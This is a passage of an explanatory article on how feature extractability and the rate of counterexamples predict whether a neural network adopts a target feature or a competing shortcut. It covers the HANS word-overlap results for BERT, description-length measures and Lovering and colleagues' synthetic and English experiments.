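# Feature extractability as a predictor of which cue a neural network adopts

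## Two rules that fit the same training data

A set of labelled examples often fits more than one rule. A neural network trained on such a set adopts one of them, but its accuracy on more examples of the same kind can't be used to tell which. Feature extractability, roughly how easily a network can extract a given property from its input, is one candidate predictor of the rule it adopts. Much of the research on extractability concerns language models, and there is similar work in computer vision.

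In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-3 sixteen labelled reviews. Eight praised a film and were labelled 1, and eight complained about a restaurant and were labelled 0. A model that detects praise gets all sixteen right, and so does a model that detects films. They give different answers only on a positive restaurant review or a negative film review.

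| | Film | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Training example, label 1 | Test example: the sentiment rule gives 1, the subject rule gives 0 |
| Negative | Test example: the sentiment rule gives 0, the subject rule gives 1 | Training example, label 0 |

The training examples come from one diagonal of the grid and the test examples from the other. The two rules disagree on every test example, so the model's test answers show which rule it adopted.

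Sentiment and subject are both *features*, meaning properties of the input, usually treated as present or absent, that a model could use to predict the label. The *target feature* is the one the experimenter intends the model to use, and it always gives the correct label. The *competing feature*, which papers also call spurious, surface or shortcut, fits all or most of the training labels too. Which feature is the target depends only on the experimenter's purpose. Someone who wanted to sort reviews by subject would make film-versus-restaurant the target without changing any of the sixteen reviews. Examples on which both features give the same label are *ambiguous data*, and examples on which they give opposite labels are *disambiguating data*.

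Si and colleagues count how often the model's answers on disambiguating data match each feature. The two proportions add up to 1, and a value near 0.5 means the model has no strong preference for either feature, though it can still be following a definite rule. At least four rules built from these two features fit the training data: go by sentiment, go by subject, answer 1 only if the review is both positive and about a film, or answer 1 if it is either. A model following the "both" rule would label every test review 0, and one following the "either" rule would label every one 1. Each would match sentiment exactly half the time, as would a model that guessed. Scoring the two test cells separately would distinguish these cases.

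### What the learner brings to the data

The sixteen reviews fit both rules equally well, so any consistent preference for one must come from the learner. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Which Features Matter* that infinitely many decision rules fit any finite training set, and that a learner's *inductive bias* is its preference among them.

In a language model, much of that bias is itself learned. *Pre-training* is the long first phase, in which a network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of raw text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter second phase, in which the same network adjusts its weights to fit labelled examples of one task. BERT, the main pre-trained model in the early research, was pre-trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. What it learned from them affects which rule it adopts during fine-tuning.

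To find out what information a network has picked up, whether or not it acts on it, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier that reads a feature from the network's internal activations. They usually hold the network's own weights fixed because otherwise, as *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) explains, the network could rearrange its representations to suit the probe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but determining whether the network's decisions depend on it requires disambiguating data.

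### Three ways to set up the conflict

Experiments differ mainly in where they let the two features disagree.

Under full ambiguity, the two features agree in every training example, and the experimenter saves all the disambiguating examples for the test. This isolates the learner's bias better than any other arrangement, but it needs a control. A model that cannot learn the target feature at all will follow the competing one by default, which would be weak evidence of a preference. Warstadt and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned their models on each feature alone, and compared preferences only in the models that succeeded.

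Adding a few examples that contradict the competing feature can show how strongly a model prefers it. Two models may both follow that feature when the training data is fully ambiguous, but differ in how many counterexamples it takes to change their behavior. Warstadt and colleagues call adding such examples *inoculation*, and used them to replace 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set. The share of training examples that contradict the competing feature is the *evidence rate*. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) varied this rate from 0% to 50%. In all of its counterexamples, the competing feature is present, the target is absent, and the label is 0. In the review grid, with sentiment as the target, that means adding scathing film reviews but no glowing restaurant reviews. Warstadt and colleagues used counterexamples from both off-diagonal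 cells.

The remaining design introduces conflict only at test time. Researchers take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, not one designed to be ambiguous, and write test examples on which the suspected shortcut fails. The training is realistic, but the researchers don't control it. If the model follows the shortcut, it may be because the shortcut was easier to learn or because it gave the right answer on nearly every training example.

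### The poverty of the stimulus

The idea of fully ambiguous training data comes from an argument in linguistics about how children learn grammar. English speakers turn "my walrus can giggle" into a question by moving "can" to the front. Two rules would produce this question. One moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "my walrus that will eat can giggle". The main-clause rule yields "can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the first-auxiliary rule yields "will my walrus that eat can giggle?", which is ungrammatical. Children reliably learn the main-clause rule, although the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that sentences that distinguish the two rules are so rare that a child may never hear one.

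*Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2020) lays out the argument for an innate structural bias in three premises: people form hypotheses about grammar from innate biases or from data, they prefer rules based on sentence structure to equally simple rules based on word order, and the raw input favours neither kind. If so, the preference must be innate. Critics have mostly disputed the claim about the input. Some found the supposedly missing sentences in collections of text, but defenders replied that there were too few to matter. Others argued that evidence from the rest of the language could teach a child that structure matters, even if questions alone could not.

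Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, turned the argument into an experimental procedure, the "poverty of the stimulus method". Adults learned a language game in which a "k" sound became "ch" before one vowel, and were then tested on words with another vowel. Those who learned the change before the vowel of "keep" did not extend it to the vowel of "cape", but those who learned it before the vowel of "cape" did extend it to "keep". In both conditions the examples fit either a narrow rule or a broad one, so the asymmetry was evidence of a bias in the learners.

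Networks suit this method because the experimenter controls everything they have seen. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, to form questions, and withheld every sentence that would separate the two rules. They tried six architectures with 100 random starting points each. Only one architecture showed a strong preference for moving the main auxiliary, and in several others nearly every network moved the first auxiliary. When the researchers probed the networks' sentence encodings, they could easily identify the main auxiliary even in networks that consistently moved the wrong one. The encodings therefore contained the information the correct rule needed, but those networks did not use it.

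Warstadt and Bowman applied the same design to BERT. On a version of the question task that asked for acceptability judgements, all 20 of their fine-tuned classifiers followed sentence structure, with over 99% accuracy. BERT also did so on two of three further tasks, though less consistently. Warstadt and Bowman caution that a model whose answers match a structural rule may have learned a different rule that gives the same answers on the test sentences. The linguistic question is still open. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes the record of computational models on question formation as mixed, with most of the successes depending on synthetic data.

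### The word-overlap puzzle

The finding that prompted the research on extractability came from natural language inference, a practical task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. The standard training set around 2019 was MNLI, with 392,702 pairs written largely by crowdworkers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. To check, they used the test-time design and generated a test set called HANS, which contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. This shortcut and two narrower versions of it fail half the time on HANS.

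BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, where guessing would have scored 50%. It labelled all of these pairs as entailment, such as "the judge called the lawyer" paired with "the lawyer called the judge". Three other models without BERT's kind of pre-training also failed on most of the cases where the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Among human readers, linguists got 97% right and crowdworkers only 76%, but the crowdworkers were about as accurate on pairs without entailment as on pairs with it. Relying on the shortcuts would have made them less accurate on pairs without it.

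Among MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 were cases of entailment and 261 were not, so the overlap shortcut held for about 90% of them. The 261 counterexamples made up less than 0.07% of the whole training set. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contained a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could handle these with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" when it sees such a negation, and still keep the overlap rule.

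This was a puzzle because there was evidence that BERT had a better cue available. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) had probed BERT for semantic roles, or who did what to whom. Given BERT's activations for a verb and a phrase, their probe identified the phrase's role with a score of 91.3. Lovering and colleagues cite this as accuracy above 90%, but it is an F1 score, which combines the share of assigned roles that were right with the share of true roles the probe found. The same probe scored 75.4 when it had only BERT's vectors for individual words, before the network had taken any context into account, so much of the 91.3 needs no understanding of the sentence. The remaining 16 points are still a large gain, and a model that can tell who called from who was called has the information it needs to reject the swapped sentence.

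In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) considered two explanations for BERT's reliance on word overlap. BERT's representations might lack the necessary syntax, or they might contain it but MNLI gave BERT too little reason to connect it with inference. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should help with others too. Min and colleagues added 1,215 pairs with subject and object swapped, and accuracy on the overlap cases where the shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73%. About 400 such pairs were enough for most of the gain. Sentences with relative clauses also improved, although the additions targeted only swaps. The results indicate that BERT could already use word order for most of the constructions. Accuracy on passive sentences was still only 13%, and there the representations themselves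 may have been at fault.

The 0% figure came from only one fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the fine-tuning 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Scores on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but scores on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. The same pre-trained network and data can thus lead to quite different rules, and a bias of this kind appears as a tendency across many runs.

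The word-overlap result has held up. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI again and searched automatically for shortcuts, without a preset list of candidates. Word overlap was among the shortcuts they found. For nine of the ten cues they tested on BERT, editing the cue out of the sentences made the model less likely to give the label associated with it. But the field has largely moved on from fine-tuned BERT. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested much larger Llama and Mistral models on five inference benchmarks, including HANS, by prompting alone. On nearly all of the benchmarks, the models did poorly with no worked examples in the prompt and far better with even one.

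BERT's results on HANS led Lovering and colleagues to ask why a model would prefer a weaker feature when it can extract a better one that the training data also supports. They hypothesize that two quantities jointly determine which feature the model adopts. These are *relative extractability*, which is how easy the target feature is to extract compared with the competing one, and the evidence rate. If the target feature is as easy to extract as its competitor, the model should adopt it with few or no counterexamples. If it is much harder to extract, the model should need many. Both quantities worked against BERT on MNLI, where counterexamples were scarce and checking whether words match is presumably easier than working out who did what to whom. Because both were unfavorable, results on HANS can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires a way to measure extractability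 and experiments that vary it independently of the evidence rate.

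## What extractability means and how it is measured

To illustrate extractability, Lovering and colleagues compare two properties of a sentence: whether the word "dog" occurs in it, and whether "dog" is the subject of the verb "run". A classifier might learn to detect both almost perfectly, but detecting the word is easier. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure that difference. Before comparing them, it helps to distinguish four claims that people often make by saying that a network "has" a feature.

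### Present, decodable, learnable, used

A feature is *present* if the input carries information about it. This is a weak claim, as *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows with the example of an intercepted message in code. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so it has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and processing the data can never increase it. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) points out that, by this measure, raw data is always at least as good as the best representation of it.

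A feature is *decodable* from a given representation if a given type of model, usually a small probe, can recover it. A representation can hold a lot of information about a label in a form too nonlinear for the chosen probe to recover. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this case as high total information but low usable information.

A feature is *quickly learnable* if a learner needs few labelled examples to predict it well. This depends heavily on the learner. Suppose each input is a string of bits and its label is the parity of a hidden subset of positions, meaning whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. Whitney and colleagues note that a program for solving linear equations will recover the hidden positions exactly once it has as many linearly independent examples as the string has bits. For an 18-bit string, that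 usually takes only slightly more than 18 examples. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 8,000 examples of an 18-bit parity, and it reached only 76% accuracy on new strings.

Finally, a model *uses* a feature if its answers depend on it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) test this by shuffling one feature's values among the test examples while leaving the other features alone. If this lowers accuracy on a balanced two-way task to 50%, and shuffling all the other features instead leaves accuracy unchanged, the model relies only on that feature.

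A probe can decode who did what to whom from BERT's representations, yet BERT fails on swapped sentences, which shows that a model may not use a feature even when it can be decoded. Extractability covers how easily a feature can be decoded and learned. It excludes use because use is the outcome researchers want to predict, and a measure that includes the outcome can't also serve as a predictor of it.

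### Why accuracy is a poor ranking

Probe accuracy, the obvious measure of extractability, is of little use for comparing features that all score near 100%. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and T5, another pre-trained language model, on each of their target features in isolation, and both models got more than 99% right every time. Scores this close together cannot explain why a model adopts one target feature readily and another only after many counterexamples. The same problem arises in vision, where Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that a linear probe could read an object's colour perfectly from an untrained image network.

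A probe's accuracy also depends on how powerful the probe is and how much data it gets. With a larger probe and more examples, a difficult feature may score as high as an easy one, and the score doesn't reflect the extra capacity and data required. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that standard probing has led to paradoxical and counter-intuitive results. A better measure would also account for how quickly the probe reached its accuracy.

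### Description length

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability with *description length*, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced to probing in 2020. The measure comes from a communication problem, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) describe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Alice and Bob have the same inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

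If the labels are 0 or 1 and Alice has no way to predict them, she needs one bit for each, so 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits. This is the *uniform code*. If Alice and Bob share a model that assigns probabilities to the labels, she can use fewer bits by giving likely labels short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A label to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. This is also the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training, so better prediction means a shorter message.

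Bob still needs the model. Sending its weights could take billions of bits, but he can build it himself. He and Alice agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first label using the untrained model's prediction. Both of them train on that label, she sends the next one using the updated model, and so on. Their models always match because they have trained on the same labels in the same way. The total cost is

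$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the *i*th input and label, and $p_i$ is the model after training on the *i* − 1 labels before it. This is the *prequential* code, short for "predictive sequential", also known as the online code. A learner that picks up a feature quickly makes expensive predictions only at the beginning, so the total is small.

Retraining a network after every label would take too long, so researchers send labels in blocks and retrain only between blocks. Later blocks are usually larger because the loss changes fastest early on. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 labels in four blocks.

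| Labels sent | Labels already learned from | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 bits | 200 × 0.7 = 140 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.01 = 6 bits | 600 × 0.3 = 180 bits |
| Total | | 126 bits | 510 bits |

A well-calibrated classifier with a loss of 0.3 bits per label is right about 95% of the time, and one with a loss of 0.01 bits per label is right about 99.9% of the time. The two features therefore differ by only about five percentage points of accuracy in the last block, even though encoding all the labels took four times as many bits for one feature as for the other.

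Lovering and colleagues define relative extractability as the competing feature's description length divided by the target's, so values above 1 mean that the target is easier to extract. The ratio is 126/510, or about 0.25, if the easy feature in the table is the competing one, and about 4 if it is the target.

Voita and Titov use the code for probing. Alice and Bob share the network's activations and train only a probe on them, so the total code length measures how easily the probe learns to read the feature from a fixed representation.

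### What changes the total

The ratio depends on when Alice stops. In the invented example, it is 110/190, or 0.58, after 200 labels, 0.36 after 400, and 0.25 after 1,000. Whitney and colleagues describe description length as the area under a curve of loss against the number of training examples, up to the size of the dataset. They show that changing this size can reverse the ranking of two representations. For example, a 100-bit parity can be predicted from the raw string or from a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. With 20 examples, the noisy copy gives 90% accuracy and the string is almost useless. With several hundred, the equation-solving program can use the string to get every label right, while the copy still gives 90%.

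To solve this, they choose a level of performance in advance and measure how hard it is to reach. One version counts the examples needed. If the loss on the invented features must be at most 0.3 bits per label, 100 examples are enough for the easy feature and the hard one needs 400. Another version, *surplus description length*, adds up only the loss above the chosen level. Donoway and colleagues subtract the trained model's remaining loss on new data from the total, which leaves the part that training removed.

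Some of the bits have nothing to do with either feature. In the table, the first block takes 100 bits in both columns because the model hasn't learned anything yet. Without it, the totals are 26 and 410, and the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.06. Donoway and colleagues warn of a similar effect in fine-tuned language models, where learning the format of the answer can dominate the early loss. Any bits common to both features move the ratio towards 1. Lovering and colleagues limit this effect by making their first block only 0.1% of the data.

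Another problem is that small early blocks cause overfitting. A classifier that has memorised a few examples may be very confident about new ones and often wrong. If it gives 99% probability to its answers but is right only half the time, each label takes 3.3 bits to encode on average, over three times as many as with no model. Suppose this happens to the hard feature in the second and third blocks of the table. Encoding those 300 labels then takes about 1,000 bits, which raises the total to about 1,280. That is more than the uniform code would need, even though the classifier still does well in the last block.

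In Lovering and colleagues' synthetic experiments, where the inputs were sequences of ten numbers, two features took more bits than the uniform code, which needs about 200,000 bits for 200,000 examples. Detecting whether a sequence's first and last numbers match took 398,000 bits, and detecting two equal neighbours took 242,000. Both features are certainly harder than checking for the number 1, which took about 300 bits. But the gap between 398,000 and 242,000 partly reflects how overconfident the early classifiers were, so it isn't a precise measure of the difference in difficulty.

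*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that every bit in the prequential code encodes a label, not a weight, so the total code length is not simply the size of the rule that the model learned. But the paper proves that the extra bits needed to encode labels while the model is still learning put an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights.

### Other ways to measure ease

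Paren observes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of a simple feature, but expects the existing definitions to correlate strongly except in carefully constructed cases. That seems plausible, but much of the evidence on extractability comes from such cases. The main alternatives to description length require quite different things from the experimenter.

| Measure | An easy feature is one that... | What the experimenter needs |
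|---|---|---|
| Linear decodability before training | a linear probe can read from the untrained network | the network's starting weights and labels for the feature |
| Amplification and nesting | enters the input at a large scale and with little nonlinear distortion | a synthetic process that generates the inputs |
| V-information complexity | linear probes can read from early layers onwards | a trained network and access to its layers |
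| Parity length | depends on a short string of bits | synthetic bit strings |
| Linear pieces | a boundary with few straight segments can separate | knowledge of how the two classes lie in the input space |

Linear decodability before training is the easiest measure to obtain. Hermann and Lampinen passed images of coloured, textured shapes through two standard image networks with random weights, and trained linear probes on the activations. Colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks represented the one that was more decodable before training. This counts as a prediction because decodability was measured before any training. However, colour had already reached the ceiling on probe accuracy, so the measure could not rank it against another equally decodable feature. Decodability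 can also vary by layer, and in one of the networks all three features became harder to decode in the later layers. For a pre-trained language model, one would have to probe the pre-trained weights instead of random ones, because those are the starting point.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use *availability* to mean how easily a model can extract and use a feature, apart from how well the feature predicts the label. They start with two hidden numbers, one for each feature, and turn each into a 100-dimensional vector. They control availability through amplification, which multiplies a feature's vector by a constant, and nesting, which passes the vector through layers of a random nonlinear network that the model must in effect undo. The input is the sum of the two vectors.

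Different measures of extractability can give different results when a feature is amplified. If a feature is made ten times larger, a linear probe can compensate with weights ten times smaller, so the feature stays exactly as decodable unless something restricts the size of the weights. The number of straight segments needed to separate the classes doesn't change either. But Hermann and colleagues found that amplification makes nonlinear networks favour a feature, while linear models stay relatively unbiased. A measure based only on what a probe could eventually decode would miss this effect.

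*V-information* makes the reader explicit. Xu and colleagues choose a family of predictors, V, and ask how much the input helps the best of them:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average loss per label that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing the input, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss with it. If the family contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information, which is the same for the encrypted message and the plain text. If the family contains only ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted message provides almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. The family can consist of small probes on frozen activations, but *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models fine-tuned with no frozen parameters also qualify.

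V-information measures how well the best predictor in the family performs, while description length also reflects how much data it takes to learn that predictor. Two features that the family can predict perfectly have the same V-information if their labels are equally balanced, even if one takes a hundred times as many examples to learn.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, get a finer ranking by measuring V-information at every layer of a trained image network. A feature's complexity is one minus the average:

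$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_V(f_\ell(x) \to z),$$

where $z$ is the feature's value for image $x$, $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, and V is a family of linear probes. Suppose that the network has ten layers and that the information at each runs from 0 to 1. A feature that probes can read fully from the second layer onwards scores 0.1, and one that they can read only at the last layer scores 0.9. Among 10,000 features, colours and lines came out as simple, and whiskers and insect legs as complex. The score assumes that each layer makes the feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a network stores a partial result in some other form and converts it later, the score will be too high.

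Parity length gives the experimenter the most exact control over difficulty. Paren uses a hidden subset of about half the positions in a string, so there are 70 possible subsets for an 8-bit string and 12,870 for a 16-bit one. Longer strings should be harder, and in general they were, but the difficulty of a given length also depended on the network. With 8,000 examples, a transformer and a plain fully connected network both reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples and the same number of training steps, the fully connected network learned 22-bit parities, but the transformer got worse. At 18 bits, the transformer's accuracy on new strings fell from 76% to 50% because it could no longer fit even its training data in the steps allowed. When Paren increased the number of steps along with the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit parity perfectly. Description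 length is affected too, because if every block gets the same number of training steps, a later model may predict worse than an earlier one, and the total will partly reflect the training budget.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the linear pieces in the decision boundary. If the positive examples lie to the right of a point on a line and the negative ones to the left, one cut separates them. If the two classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts. The count is exact for such data. It doesn't depend on the learner, so it can't reflect differences between architectures. Nobody knows the count for photographs. When Shah and colleagues join pictures of digits to pictures of vehicles, they treat the digits as the simple feature by analogy with the synthetic data.

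### Is the prediction circular?

Lovering and colleagues present their measure as a form of probing, and their hypothesis is about what is extractable after pre-training. But they compute description length by training the whole classifier "without freezing any parameters". Their measure therefore reflects how easily the model learns a feature during fine-tuning, which may differ from how easily a probe can read it from the frozen pre-trained activations.

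If extractability means how easily a model learns a feature, then predicting that the model will learn the more extractable feature seems circular. The way extractability was measured in the English experiments strengthens this objection. It was often difficult to write sentences with the target feature but without the competing one, so Lovering and colleagues measured the target's description length by training the classifier to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the competing one. The same two kinds of sentence teach the model to reject the competing feature in the main experiment. In the synthetic data, where the researchers could compare this method with the direct one, both ranked the four target features in the same order, although the totals for the hardest feature were 398,000 and 607,000 bits.

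The hypothesis is that how hard each feature is to learn alone predicts which one a model will follow when both are available, and how much contrary evidence it will take to change that. Experiments could show this to be false, because description length comes from training on one feature at a time, and a model that can use both might behave differently. It might learn the easier feature first and then drop it after a handful of counterexamples, however large the difference in ease. It might combine the two, or computations it develops for one might help it learn the other.

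Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put a claim of this kind to a demanding test. They assume that a network behaves as if it were choosing the cheapest way to send its training labels. Each candidate feature has a one-off cost, the bits needed to learn it, and a running cost, the bits per label that remain afterwards. An easy but unreliable feature is cheapest for a small dataset. A harder and more reliable one becomes cheaper at

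$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{c_{\text{easy}} - c_{\text{hard}}}$$

examples, where *L* is the one-off cost and *c* the running cost. Suppose that the harder feature costs 400 bits more to learn and then predicts perfectly. If the easy feature is right 90% of the time, it leaves 0.47 bits per label, and the switch should come at about 850 examples. If it is right 99% of the time, it leaves only 0.08 bits, and the switch should come at about 5,000. The formula thus trades the two quantities in Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis against each other in a common unit.

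The test used images of handwritten digits, in which the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark could all help predict the label. Marty and colleagues estimated how hard each feature was to learn from images in which they had shuffled everything else, and calculated the dataset size at which networks should switch from relying on one feature to another. They then trained new networks on the full images with datasets of different sizes, and recorded when the switch occurred. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Some of this agreement comes from settings that changed how reliable a feature was, which would move the switch even if the difficulty of learning each feature had no effect. Increasing the number of watermark patterns that a network had to memorise gave more direct evidence, because both the predicted and observed switch to the watermark moved to larger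 datasets. The formula predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually because a real network can rely partly on each feature.

The objection is harder to answer for measures taken after training. Fel and colleagues found that complex features tend to matter less to a network's decisions, and that the features that matter most become readable at earlier layers during training, which lowers their complexity scores. A feature's low score in a trained network may therefore result from the network's reliance on it. Measuring decodability before training avoids this problem, and so would using Voita and Titov's method with the pre-trained weights frozen. However, Lovering and colleagues' description lengths can't show whether a frozen probe predicts a fine-tuned model's choices as well as whole-model training does.

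## How much contrary evidence a harder feature needs

To test their hypothesis, Lovering and colleagues measured the relative extractability of many pairs of features, then trained models on each pair at increasing evidence rates. They began with sequences of numbers and went on to English sentences.

### Four kinds of example

Two features that can each be present or absent divide all possible examples into four groups.

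| Group | Target feature | Competing feature | Label | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | present | present | 1 | half, before any replacement |
| Neither | absent | absent | 0 | half, before any replacement |
| Competing-only | absent | present | 0 | 0% to 50% |
| Target-only | present | absent | 1 | none |

Lovering and colleagues start with fully ambiguous training data, then replace some of it with competing-only examples at seven evidence rates: 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

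At an evidence rate of *r*, "both" examples make up (1 − *r*)/2 of the data and competing-only examples make up *r*. The competing feature therefore appears with label 1 more often than with label 0 when *r* is below one third. At a rate of 50%, only a third of the examples that contain the competing feature have label 1. A model that could detect only the competing feature would do best by always answering 0, and would be right on 75% of the training examples.

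The simplest measure of reliance on the competing feature is the error on competing-only test examples. A model that follows the competing feature gets all of them wrong. But a model that always answers 0 gets all of them right, so a low error doesn't prove that the model has adopted the target. Lovering and colleagues therefore also define a threshold, the lowest evidence rate at which the model does almost perfectly on the whole test set:

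$$r^* = \min\{\, r : F(r) > 0.99 \,\}.$$

Here $F(r)$ is the F-score (F1) after training at rate *r*, which is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's 1s that are correct and the share of true 1s that it labels 1. In the English experiments, the test set had 1,000 examples from every group except target-only. A model that follows the competing feature scores 0.67, and one that always answers 0 scores 0. A model that makes no other mistakes can mislabel at most 20 of the 1,000 competing-only examples and still pass.

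### Sequences of numbers

For the first experiments, Lovering and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. They paired each of four target features with the same competing feature, the presence of the number 2, which took the network about 400 bits to learn.

| Target feature | Shortened example | Description length of the target (bits) | Relative extractability |
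|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 290 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 175,740 | 0.002 |
| Has two equal neighbours | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242,200 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 7 2 11 12 7 | 397,640 | 0.001 |

The network made no errors on the target "contains a 1" when 0.1% of the training sequences, or 200 out of 200,000, contradicted the competing feature. It still failed on the target "first number equals last" when a large part of the training data contradicted that feature.

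One of the four targets is slightly easier to learn than its competitor, and the other three take roughly 400 to 1,100 times as many bits. With no targets in between, the results don't show how the required evidence grows as a target gets harder. Lovering and colleagues say that more features with a wider spread would make the result more solid.

When the networks failed on the harder targets, they had learned to label "both" examples correctly but not target-only ones. The training data never contains a target-only example, so the rule "answer 1 if both features are present" fits the data perfectly at every evidence rate. A network that adopts this rule has learned to detect the target and no longer answers 1 when only the competing feature is present, but it gets every target-only example wrong. Adding more competing-only examples can't correct this, because the rule already labels them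 correctly.

### Two kinds of counterexample

In an earlier experiment, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), three of the same researchers, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, included target-only examples in training. They used the same four target features and a similar LSTM. They started with 200,000 ambiguous sequences and added competing-only and target-only examples, testing every combination of ten amounts of each, from 0 to 100,000, in a total of 1,191 training runs.

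Adding counterexamples of one kind mainly improved accuracy on that kind. In a regression across all runs, the number of competing-only examples had a clear positive effect on competing-only accuracy (coefficient 0.37) and no detectable effect on target-only accuracy (0.03). The number of target-only examples had a strong positive effect on target-only accuracy (0.46) and a small negative effect on competing-only accuracy.

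The harder the target, the more sensitive the network was to the mix of training examples. With "contains a 1", networks followed the target alone even when there was just one competing-only example for every 10,000 "both" examples. With "two equal neighbours" and equal numbers of competing-only and "both" examples, networks stopped using the competing feature but did not properly use the target either, except in some runs with a very large number of target-only examples.

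Adding a small number of counterexamples sometimes lowered accuracy on other examples. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 target-only examples, roughly 1% of the data, accuracy rose on target-only and "both" examples but stayed flat or fell on the other two groups. They interpreted this as the network switching from one rule about the competing feature to another. It had answered 0 whenever there was no 2, and it began to answer 1 in those cases, still without using the target. Accuracy rose in all four groups together only with larger numbers of counterexamples, a result that no rule based on the competing feature alone could produce.

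When developers repair a dataset by adding counterexamples, the more useful kind is often harder to get. Templates can easily generate sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, but a person probably has to write the pairs with entailment and no overlap. If developers add and test on only the template-generated pairs, they may conclude that the model has learned to use syntax when it has only stopped relying on overlap.

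The two sets of experiments also disagree about which feature is hardest. Jha and colleagues measured about 250,000 bits for "two equal neighbours" and 120,000 for "first number equals last", while the later measurements put them in the opposite order. The networks were nearly the same apart from their activation functions. Because overfitting inflated the later totals, any ranking of features this difficult is unreliable. The gap between these features and "contains a 1" is far too large for overfitting to affect that comparison.

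Jha and colleagues kept the initial training set at one size, so they could not tell whether the number of counterexamples (2,000) or their share of the data (1%) mattered. The same uncertainty applies to the evidence threshold. A rate of 0.1% meant 200 counterexamples in the number experiments and two in the English ones, where the training sets had 2,000 sentences.

### English sentences

In the English experiments, models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the target feature was whether a sentence obeyed one of three rules. The first is that a verb must agree with its subject. The second is that a word like "ever" needs a suitable context, such as a negation that applies to it. The third is that a verb like "recognize" needs an object unless an earlier question word such as "what" fills that role. Linguists call the link between the question word and the missing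 object's position a filler-gap dependency.

| Rule | Competing feature | Both (grammatical) | Competing-only (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
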